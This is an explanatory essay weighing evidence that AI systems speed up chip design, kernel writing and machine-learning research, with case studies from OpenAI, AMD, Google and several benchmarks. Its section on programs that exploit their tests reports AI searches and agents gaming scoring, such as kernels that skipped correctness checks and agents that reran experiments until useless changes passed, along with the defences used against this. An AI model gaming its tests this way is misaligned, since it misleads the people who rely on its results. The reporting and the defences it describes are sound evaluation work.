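OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the team got the area savings by taking "components that humans have already optimized" and using a lot of computing power to have the model look for improvements, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. A model of modest general ability can apparently do this work well if it gets many attempts and software can score them. The savings are therefore good evidence that AI can improve circuits, but weak evidence that the improvement depends on high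 general capability.

### The nine-month schedule

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had taken its Jalapeño chip from design to production in nine months, and that its models had sped up the work. Engineers, existing software and another company did much of that work. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) notes that readers may be tempted to conclude that AI can now design chips, then turns to Brockman's more measured account.

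ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) measures the nine months from the first RTL to tape-out, when a company sends the finished design for manufacture. The figure therefore excludes any planning the team did before it began writing RTL. Even so, Tom's Hardware called the nine-month cycle "ultra fast".

Brockman said that the models found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks. Saving weeks is small compared with nine months, and without the models the team might have kept the larger circuits and finished on the same date.

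OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) also credits the models with exploring possible designs and shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification, but doesn't estimate how much time this saved. Earlier models helped to design the chip, and OpenAI's newest models have mostly been used to program it.

In an interview conducted by OpenAI, Richard Ho, who leads the company's hardware programme, discussed the models' part in designing and improving the chip. But he describes the architecture in terms of decisions his team made. "We optimized the architecture around the kernels, memory movement, networking, and serving patterns", he told the press in June. Kernels are the small programs that do a model's heaviest calculations. Ho had previously worked on Google's AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, accepts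 that AI is speeding up chip design, but finds the chip unsurprising given OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and very strong team.

Some of the expertise came from Broadcom, which helps other companies develop custom chips. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge.

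On three public language models, the finished chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with, calculated from each chip's rated power. A 10% to 13% saving in arithmetic logic could not produce a gain of that size by itself. OpenAI attributes the result to designing the chip, memory, network and software together, for example by keeping the data a model needs close to the circuits that use it. Most of the tests in the previous section do not cover architectural choices like these.

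### AMD's circuit blocks

The work with AMD is a harder test than Jalapeño, because AMD's engineers had already spent years improving the circuits. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics processor. Synopsys design software then checked that each change preserved the block's behaviour, and measured the block's power, performance and area (PPA).

The best result was a 14% improvement in power, performance and area. OpenAI says the two companies made about a year's normal progress in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture, and others in the production files for later versions. AMD has also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

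AMD's decision to use the changes is stronger evidence than the 14% gain. A faulty block could ruin an expensive chip, so AMD had good reason to check them carefully. The percentage is harder to interpret. 雷峰网 points out that OpenAI hasn't broken it down into power, speed and area, and that a gain on one block is not a gain on the whole graphics processor. The 14% is also the largest gain, not the average. Tests of the manufactured chips could show how much of the gain remains in the finished hardware.

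The comparison with a year's progress applies only to improving these blocks. AMD still has to verify the whole chip and wait for the factory to make it, so its next product won't arrive 2.4 times sooner.

### Five models on two small processors

OpenAI also compared five of its models on the same design work, which it could not do with Jalapeño or AMD's products. It used PicoRV32 and Ibex, two open-source processors built for RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone may use for free. In one task, the model had to make the processor faster, starting from the existing RTL. In the other, it had to design the processor from only a written specification and a template for its connections. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across models, tasks, processors and token budgets.

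The speed of a processor depends on two things:

instructions per second = instructions per clock cycle × clock frequency

Increasing a processor's clock frequency often reduces the number of instructions it completes per cycle, and vice versa. If a designer divides the work into more stages, each stage is shorter and the clock can run faster, but the processor wastes more cycles when it mispredicts the next instruction. OpenAI combined the two in its score. It measured instructions per cycle on programs the model hadn't seen, and estimated clock frequency with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original processor.

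GPT-6.2 Astra, using about 112,000 tokens per run, had the highest average score of the five models at improving the existing RTL of PicoRV32 and Ibex. On PicoRV32, its average was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. All five models scored higher when they started from the specification. On that task, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on a scale that OpenAI adjusted to make designs comparable.

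Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra is close to a direct test of whether newer general models are better at chip design, since the developer, the tasks and the token budget stayed the same. GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly better at these tasks, but the reason is much less clear.

OpenAI was working with AMD and developing a second generation of Jalapeño during 2026, so it had good reasons to train its models on circuits. A newer model may have had more training on RTL as well as more general capability, so the higher score fits both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's.

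The fixed token budget may also have favoured the newer model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as getting better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If it uses half as many tokens per attempt, it can try twice as many designs within 112,000 tokens. This is an advantage for a customer who pays by the token, but it is different from greater skill in circuit design.

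PicoRV32 also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Its designer made it small rather than fast, and it takes about four clock cycles per instruction on average. Overlapping instructions, a standard textbook technique, lets a processor finish nearly one per cycle, and the scoring rules allowed 16 times the area. At the same clock frequency, cutting the average from four cycles to two would double the processor's speed. A model could therefore double its score by applying this one technique more reliably, whereas AMD's blocks offer no such easy gains.

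The high scores for designs that started from the specification also need careful interpretation. A model starting afresh could leave out the original processor's performance counters and some of its extra instructions, though a customer might need them. OpenAI acknowledges this and says future tests should include stricter requirements, tighter area limits and timing checks after physical design.

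Results from five models by one developer can't show how closely chip-design skill follows general capability, because both may simply have risen over time. Newer models don't always do better. On AIChipBench, GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed the newer GPT-6 Astra.

In addition to its general models, OpenAI is training a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, with Synopsys. Uko (2026) reported the partnership in October in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. GPT-Synopsys will operate chip-design software itself. For instance, it should be able to read a report that a path is too slow and then revise the circuit. The model was still in development in late November, so nobody could yet compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

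The project suggests that OpenAI expects extra training in chip design to add something its best general model lacks, although the partnership may also have commercial motives. Cadence took a similar approach with Maestro. A fair comparison would give the general model the same Synopsys tools and budget as the specialised one.

### A processor from a 219-word specification

The start-up Verkor has tried to automate a much larger share of the process. In 2026 it reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a working processor in 12 hours. The agent runs on general-purpose models. It wrote the RTL, tested it and ran the software that produced the layout. The processor, called VerCore, has a clock frequency of 1.48 GHz.

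The specification is short but settles many of the important design choices. It requires a simple five-stage processor that starts at most one instruction per clock cycle and keeps instructions in order. It also specifies how to build the registers and which layout software to use. Computer-architecture courses teach this kind of processor, and many public examples exist. The agent could also compare its processor's results with correct ones from Spike, a program that simulates RISC-V instructions.

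The agent still had difficult engineering to do. The specification set a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz, or 0.625 nanoseconds per cycle. The agent had to assume that input signals would arrive 70% of the way through the clock cycle, which left less than 0.2 nanoseconds for any logic between an input and the next register. VerCore's clock cycle lasts 0.676 nanoseconds, about 8% longer than the target.

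Verkor compares VerCore's speed with that of a 2011 Intel Celeron, a low-cost processor. The comparison uses CoreMark, a small benchmark. The specification required the agent to maximise VerCore's CoreMark score, so VerCore might compare less well on other programs. VerCore's layout also assumes much smaller and faster transistors than the Celeron had, so some of its speed comes from the manufacturing process rather than the design.

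Nobody has manufactured VerCore. Its layout follows ASAP7, a set of rules that Arizona State University developed with the chip-design company Arm to imitate a modern manufacturing process. No factory makes chips to those rules. A real chip would need a new layout and many more checks.

Designing a processor of this size did not require Verkor's own software. The Claude Sonnet run described earlier, which reached 1.55 GHz, used the same imitation process and Anthropic's ordinary coding agent. It produced four versions of a RISC-V processor with tokens worth $9.80 at normal prices. Each version passed all 40 standard tests, and the final check simulated the gates from the finished layout.

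The ordinary agent succeeded partly because it built the design in steps. It first made a simple version that completes each instruction in one cycle and checked it against the instruction set definition. It then checked faster versions against this one, instruction by instruction. Engineers work in much the same way, and the method gives an agent the detailed feedback that helped so much in AIChipBench.

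Both projects show that general-purpose models can take a small, familiar processor through every stage. They are weaker evidence about industrial chips, which contain many blocks that must work together and for which there may be no public example to follow.

### AlphaChip, a system without language

Google's AlphaChip places macros, the large blocks of a chip such as its memories, while other software places the smaller gates. It cannot write RTL or answer questions. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues introduced the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). Richard Ho, who later led the work on Jalapeño, was a co-author.

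Placement is hard because there are so many possibilities. There are about 10²⁹⁸ ways to put 100 different blocks on a grid of 1,000 squares. AlphaChip places one block at a time, and when it has finished, a program estimates how good the layout is:

cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and density measures how tightly the cells are packed. The constants λ and γ set how much each counts towards the cost, which the system learns to lower through reinforcement learning. The system trains on earlier chip blocks before starting a new one, so it can reuse what it learned about placement.

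Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that their method, AlphaChip, took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google has since used it on several generations of its AI chips. The company says AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of the Trillium generation, with wires 6.2% shorter than in the experts' layouts.

Other researchers doubted that Google's method was better than existing software. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt parts of the system that Google hadn't released and tested it on public designs. A commercial tool and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, generally did better.

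Simulated annealing starts with any layout and repeatedly tries a small change, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, it still keeps the change with a probability of

e^(−Δ/T)

The temperature, T, starts high and gradually drops. When T is 4, the program accepts a change that makes the layout 2 units worse about 61% of the time, which helps it escape from layouts that no single swap can improve. When T is 0.5, it accepts the same change less than 2% of the time. The program does not learn from one chip to the next.

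Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), objecting that Cheng and colleagues had not trained the system on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power and had stopped some of the training too soon. These objections are serious because learning from earlier blocks is the method's main claimed advantage over simulated annealing. *Nature* had meanwhile reviewed the original paper and kept it, with an addendum that describes the method in more detail.

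The critics Cheng, Kahng and colleagues still favoured simulated annealing in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025), which covers the pre-trained version that Google had released by then. The dispute is hard to settle because Google's best evidence comes from its own chips, whose designs are private, while the critics' evidence comes from public designs that Google did not use to develop the system. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is a good sign that it is useful for its own chips, but it doesn't show that the best alternative would do worse with the same computing power.

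Whichever side is right, a program can be very good at an engineering task without any general capability. AlphaChip is an example if Google is right, and simulated annealing is a more extreme one if the critics are, since it uses no information about chips beyond the cost formula and the permitted moves.

These programs depend on people to supply that formula and to decide that wire length, congestion and density are the right things to measure. Neither program could notice that the chip needed a different memory. General-purpose agents can make some of those decisions, but they still use narrow programs for placement. Design Conductor, for example, used OpenROAD, a set of open-source design tools, to place VerCore's gates.

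## Optimising the code that AI runs on

How fast an AI chip works also depends on its kernels, the small programs that each run one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Training or running a large model repeats a few kernels many times, so a faster kernel directly reduces the cost of doing either.

Kernels are hard to write well because moving numbers to and from memory often takes longer than calculating with them. Suppose a program must double each of a billion numbers and then add a second list of a billion, with two bytes per number. If each step has its own kernel, the first reads 2 gigabytes and writes 2, and the second reads 4 and writes 2, for a total of 10. A single kernel that does both steps reads 4 gigabytes and writes 2, for a total of 6. An Nvidia H200, a graphics processor (GPU) that many AI companies use, can move 4.8 terabytes a second. Combining the steps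 therefore cuts the minimum time from about 2.1 milliseconds to 1.25, although the arithmetic is the same.

Kernel writing is probably the self-improvement task that a program can score most quickly and reliably. The program runs the old and new kernels on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times both, often within seconds. New chips and training methods take much longer to test. If general-purpose models can do any specialised engineering well, they should be able to write kernels well, so success here is weaker evidence about work that is harder to check.

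The check is still imperfect. Like a circuit simulation, it covers only some inputs, and it must allow small differences between the outputs because computers round their results.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, uses general-purpose models to improve programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). An engineer supplies a starting program, which can be crude but must run, then marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that scores any version. For a kernel, the score could be its speed on typical inputs, or zero if any output is wrong.

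AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database to improve and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a Gemini model for a better version. The model replies with edits, each listing the lines to find and their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and tests the new program, starting with quick tests and running longer ones only if the program looks promising. It adds good programs to the database so that the next round can build on them.

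The database keeps programs that are good in different ways, because a system that always built on the current best program would soon be stuck making small variations on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions length and complexity as ways to distinguish them. AlphaEvolve also uses ideas from methods that let several populations of programs develop separately.

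The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced suggestions quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones.

This combination outperformed AlphaTensor, one of Google's own specialised systems, which worked only on matrix multiplication. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor had found an improvement only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimisation program as a starting point, and AlphaEvolve rewrote large parts of it.

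### Gains at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists several improvements to the company's own systems. In one, a better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made an important kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, since making 5.3% of the work 1.23 times as fast saves 1% of the total. Speeding up this kernel could therefore save at most about 5% of the training time.

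AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by as much as 32.5%. It found a new rule for scheduling data-centre jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips, much as OpenAI's models later did for Jalapeño.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so speeding up Gemini's training is a case of AI improving AI. But the gain is small. Google would need 69 successive cuts of 1%, each from a new source, to halve the training time. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because Google says optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

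A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in TPU design. In two days it had found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. It had also cut by 20% the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The payments company Klarna, an outside customer, had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Google's use of these programs in production is good evidence that they work, but the company has not published how often the search fails.

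### Kernel and performance tests

KernelBench, from February 2025, tests how well models can rewrite 250 pieces of code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, as kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. When it came out, the best models wrote a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

Later claims of large speed-ups depend on the baseline the kernel is compared with. If a new kernel takes 2 milliseconds and ordinary PyTorch takes 6, the kernel is three times as fast. But PyTorch can compile its code first, and if that cuts its time to 2.5 milliseconds, the same kernel is only 1.25 times as fast. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that their gains depended heavily on the choice of baseline. It gave each model a single attempt at a kernel, without the feedback that raised scores so much on RTL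 tests.

SOL-ExecBench, from March 2026, avoids the problem by comparing kernels with the hardware's limits. In the example of the two lists, that limit is 1.25 milliseconds. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists SOL-ExecBench alongside FlashInfer-Bench, which covers eight types of kernel used to run language models. The survey suggests that general coding agents such as Claude Code may make specialised kernel agents unnecessary, but it also names scarce training data as a major bottleneck, as it is for RTL.

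The GSO benchmark tests performance engineering on larger programs. According to Epoch AI, each task comes from a speed-up that a programmer made to public software. The model gets the code as it was before that change and succeeds if its version passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the human speed-up. For example, if the programmer cut a job from 10 seconds to 4, a 2.5x speed-up, the model needs at least a 2.375x speed-up, which means finishing in about 4.2 seconds or less.

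In the first results on the *GSO* project page, the best model, from Anthropic's Claude 4 family, succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks with one attempt each. Claude 4 models could already fix more than 70% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so skill at fixing bugs was a poor guide to skill at making code faster. Late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25%, with Gemini 3 Pro second (GSO, 2025). Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these scores don't show what AI could do by late 2026.

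Newer models usually do better on these tests, but the order is loose. AlgoTune, which measures how much faster models can make a set of functions than reference versions, had these models at the top of its leaderboard in early 2026:

| Model | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.77 |
| o4-mini | 1.72 |
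| DeepSeek R1 | 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.52 |

The five newest of these models hold the top five places. But GPT-5.4 is behind its predecessor GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 is behind both o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, which are older and weaker on most general measures. GPT-5 also trailed the older o3 on GSO in an earlier update, from summer 2025. A general score is better for telling generations of models apart than for choosing between models of the same generation, as expected from range restriction.

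### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, and by April 2026 the official history credited four records to AI agents, according to a summary by 4o4 AI.

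Some of the contest's ideas also work on large models. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that came from an early record in the contest. But METR warns that improvements to such a small model may not matter in models with a hundred billion parameters or more, and that the contest's history omits all the ideas that failed.

In a separate note, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the contest costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It proposes measuring agents by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%, so an agent with the same budget would have to achieve more than that to be worth using. The two budgets may not be directly comparable, because the agent's may include computing costs that the human figure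 leaves out.

Agents have advanced quickly on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled even to reproduce known records from detailed hints. By May 2026 they were setting new records. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 worked on the problem for two weeks. Opus cut the number of steps to 2,930, below the human record of 2,990 at the time.

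That August, the company ran a larger comparison without internet access, so the agents couldn't look up other people's submissions. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and by then the latest human claim was 2,600. The table shows the best run for some of the models and how much of that 690-step gap each run closed.

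| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 days |
| Grok 4.6 | Ended earlier | 3,220 | 10.1% | 0.6 days |
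| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5, which led all eight of Artificial Analysis's indices, also came first here. The general ranking holds less clearly further down, since Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5, though its run was much shorter. Two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable's lead over Opus 5 was only 35 steps at that point, so it could have been luck, and the final gap of 10 steps between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is very weak evidence of a real difference. Fable's final lead of 194 steps is more convincing, although Fable also had three times as long as Opus 5.

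None of the models invented a fundamentally new method, and almost all of them found the same useful ideas. The better models ran better experiments, which matters because the final loss depends partly on the random seed. Prime Intellect accepts a result only if the average of eight runs is below 3.27859, which should happen by luck alone about one time in a thousand. That rule implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run.

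Suppose a change really lowers the loss by 0.0005. If an agent compares one run with the change and one without, the difference in loss has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0013, or about 0.0018, so the better method will look worse 39% of the time. Weaker models dropped ideas after one such test, while stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas when other parts of the method had changed. In 42 runs, the model also discovered that runs with the same seed differ much less, so it could detect small gains with less compute. These experimental habits would be useful in almost any field, and they are a plausible way for general capability to help with specialised work.

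### Programs that exploit their tests

Automatic scoring rewards whatever the test measures, even if the program is useless. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search for faster kernels, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch. Users soon found that one kernel with a reported 150-fold speed-up ran about three times slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The reference program had apparently left the right answer in memory, so a kernel that did hardly any work could return that answer as its output.

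A search loop makes this kind of failure more likely, because if one attempt in a thousand exploits the test, that attempt gets the best score and the loop builds on it.

Agents have exploited statistical tests too. Before its August 2026 experiment, Prime Intellect had seen models misuse the number of training runs to get a result accepted. A useless change with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. Prime Intellect therefore kept the eight seeds and the program that judges the results fixed. Its monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

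GSO now publishes a second set of scores that penalise deceptive optimisations. One such optimisation is memoization, in which a program stores a result and returns it when the same input comes up again. Memoization is legitimate in many programs, but if a benchmark times the same input repeatedly, the benchmark ends up measuring how fast the program can look up a stored answer.

Hidden inputs are a partial remedy, though *KernelBench-Verified* concludes that they are essential. Feedback on failed tests can undermine them, as it can with RTL agents. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) used two other defences in training the model to write kernels. A program checked whether the generated kernel code could be reached, and then a separate copy of GPT-5 looked for known tricks.

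### The RSA records

Two factoring records from September 2026 are useful evidence because anyone can check the results by multiplying two primes together. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of the reverse problem, finding the two primes whose product is a given large number.

Since 2020, the largest publicly factored RSA challenge number had been 829 bits long. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, published a factor of the 862-bit RSA-260. The role of AI was unclear at first. Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reported conflicting accounts, including Lu's dubious claim to have used pencil and paper. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude and published both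 primes in *RSA-896*.

The usual method is to find two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For 91, 10 and 3 work, because 100 and 9 both leave a remainder of 9. So 91 divides 10² − 3², which is (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and the factors are 7 and 13. For large targets, software collects an enormous number of partial matches and combines them. Much of the collecting can be split into independent jobs that a large group of GPUs can run in parallel.

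Claude adapted CADO-NFS, an open-source factoring program, to run on GPUs. It also managed the computation on up to 2,048 GPUs that were idle between other jobs, according to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the total at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs on average.

By the standard formula for the work the method requires, factoring RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work as the 2020 record. The new record came from engineering and a large amount of computing power, since Claude did not make the underlying method meaningfully faster. It shows that a general coding agent can move specialised mathematical software to new hardware, which normally takes an expert. It is unclear how much guidance Weis gave, and nobody has compared Claude's version with one written by a GPU specialist.

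### The model, the search and the computing power

As with Jalapeño's circuits, extra attempts can make up for a weaker model. If each suggestion has a probability p of being an improvement, the chance of at least one improvement in n independent suggestions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of finding an improvement on each attempt has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance per attempt needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same odds. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor from 2023, used small models and millions of attempts, and larger models brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of attempts, and its results improve with better models.

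This trade depends on tests that need little computing time. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing time evaluating one program, so evaluating a thousand programs would take about 100,000 hours, and evaluating a million would be impractical. A more capable model should therefore be most valuable where each test is slow, as in chip layout.

The search procedure also matters. When Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve, results got worse if it used only small models or if it kept returning to the original program instead of building on its improvements, as Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve* summarises. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source search that beat two others on six of nine problems under matched conditions. It also equalled or beat the published results of Google's AlphaEvolve on five of nine.

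In the speedrun, the model seems to have mattered more than the computing power. Fable 5's best run used at most 1,670 GPU-hours, while the two agents in May used about 14,000 between them and ended with a worse result. But a newer model may have learned useful methods that were published after the older models were trained. GPT-5.5 set records in May, when it could look up other people's work, yet in August it closed only 8% of the gap in about a day. Much of its earlier success may have come from internet access and the longer search.

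Persistence also varied between agents. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) recalls that Claude Code stopped every nine or ten hours in the May experiment because it concluded that no further progress was possible. Codex hardly ever stopped, but Claude Code ended with the record even though it spent about a third of the time idle, waiting for him to tell it to continue.

People contribute more than the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scoring until the search produced valid solutions. A kernel requires much less of this work, because engineers already know what the output should be and agree that faster is better.

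## Machine-learning research

Unlike writing a kernel, machine-learning research requires deciding which questions are worth asking and what would count as an answer. It also involves engineering experiments, reproducing other people's results, choosing what to try and judging whether a result is real. General-purpose models do the engineering well, but experts still reject the papers that models produce on their own. Even so, there is fairly good evidence that AI is already speeding up research at one of the leading developers.

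### Engineering an experiment

The early tests gave a model data or a program, and a metric to improve. OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The original entries provide a human baseline. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests, or 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each.

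METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compared AI agents with human experts more carefully, using seven research-engineering tasks. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours, split over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained much less from extra time.

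By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research skill had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish a good model from a better one. This is according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR likewise conclude, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

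FrontierML, a benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, leaves more of the work to the agent, which must develop its own experiments and measures of success. It has 25 machine-learning research tasks, each with a 12-hour limit and access to Nvidia H100 GPUs. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models fell below the target. A target is less informative than a human baseline because it doesn't show how well a good researcher would have done in the same 12 hours. But the contrast with the saturated tests is what one would expect if models are much better at improving a given metric than at choosing which one to improve.

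Engineering is the part of research where performance most clearly follows general capability. In Prime Intellect's training contest, the model that led the general rankings came first, although the lower places matched those rankings only loosely. Developers also train their models heavily on programming, so the models have had more direct practice at engineering than at any other part of research.

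### Reproducing a paper and rediscovering its idea

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published result. The agent reads one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, writes the code from scratch and runs the experiments. OpenAI and the papers' authors divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, which another model grades. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, based on the best of three attempts.

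Epoch AI's InnovationEval is much more demanding than PaperBench because agents have to devise a method themselves instead of being given one. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They chose a recent paper that the models had never seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to find a new technique that brought as large an improvement as SDPO's.

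The best attempts reached 15% of SDPO's gain, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. For example, if SDPO raised a test score from 50% to 60%, the best agent's technique would raise it to 51.5%.

This is a demanding standard, because Owen and Bye picked a method that was already known to work, and most ideas that human researchers try don't work. If one good research group in ten would have found something as useful as SDPO in the same time, an agent as good as an average group would still fail nine times out of ten. The result also rests on a single technique, but it does show that the agents couldn't reliably produce an advance of this size on demand, which a fully automated researcher would need to do fairly often.

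### Choosing what to try

Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere have tested the whole research process with what they call a shadow evaluation, part of a series of open-ended tests named CRUX. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an AI system each paper's research question. The system did its own research and wrote its own paper, which the original authors then reviewed. The authors had already spent months on the same question, so they were better placed than a busy reviewer to spot a weak experiment.

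The two questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of neural network no longer resembles the data it was built for. Nature Portfolio's article on the Chinese site Huxiu describes the system, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a modified version of the OpenClaw harness. It could search the internet, start subagents and simulate peer review, and it had six days and $3,000 of credits for each paper.

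The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering went well. The system ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, wrote a plausible review of earlier work and made some modest discoveries. But it committed to a hypothesis too early and kept using methods that had failed, narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little.

*智能的边界* (科技小蘑菇, 2026) adds that the reviewers found the experimental design strange and hard to follow, and that one objected that the system had drawn a general conclusion from a few failed tests. After negative feedback, the system added caveats to its existing conclusions when it should have designed new experiments. It used less than half of its model budget, so a shortage of money can't explain the failure.

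Two papers are a very small sample. People who wrote a competing paper may also judge a different approach to their own question harshly, and there was no comparison with human researchers given the same six days. Some outside experts think a harness with tighter controls would have prevented some of the problems, and the researchers are still improving theirs. A better harness could easily stop a system from finishing early, but it is harder to see how one would supply the judgement to abandon a bad hypothesis.

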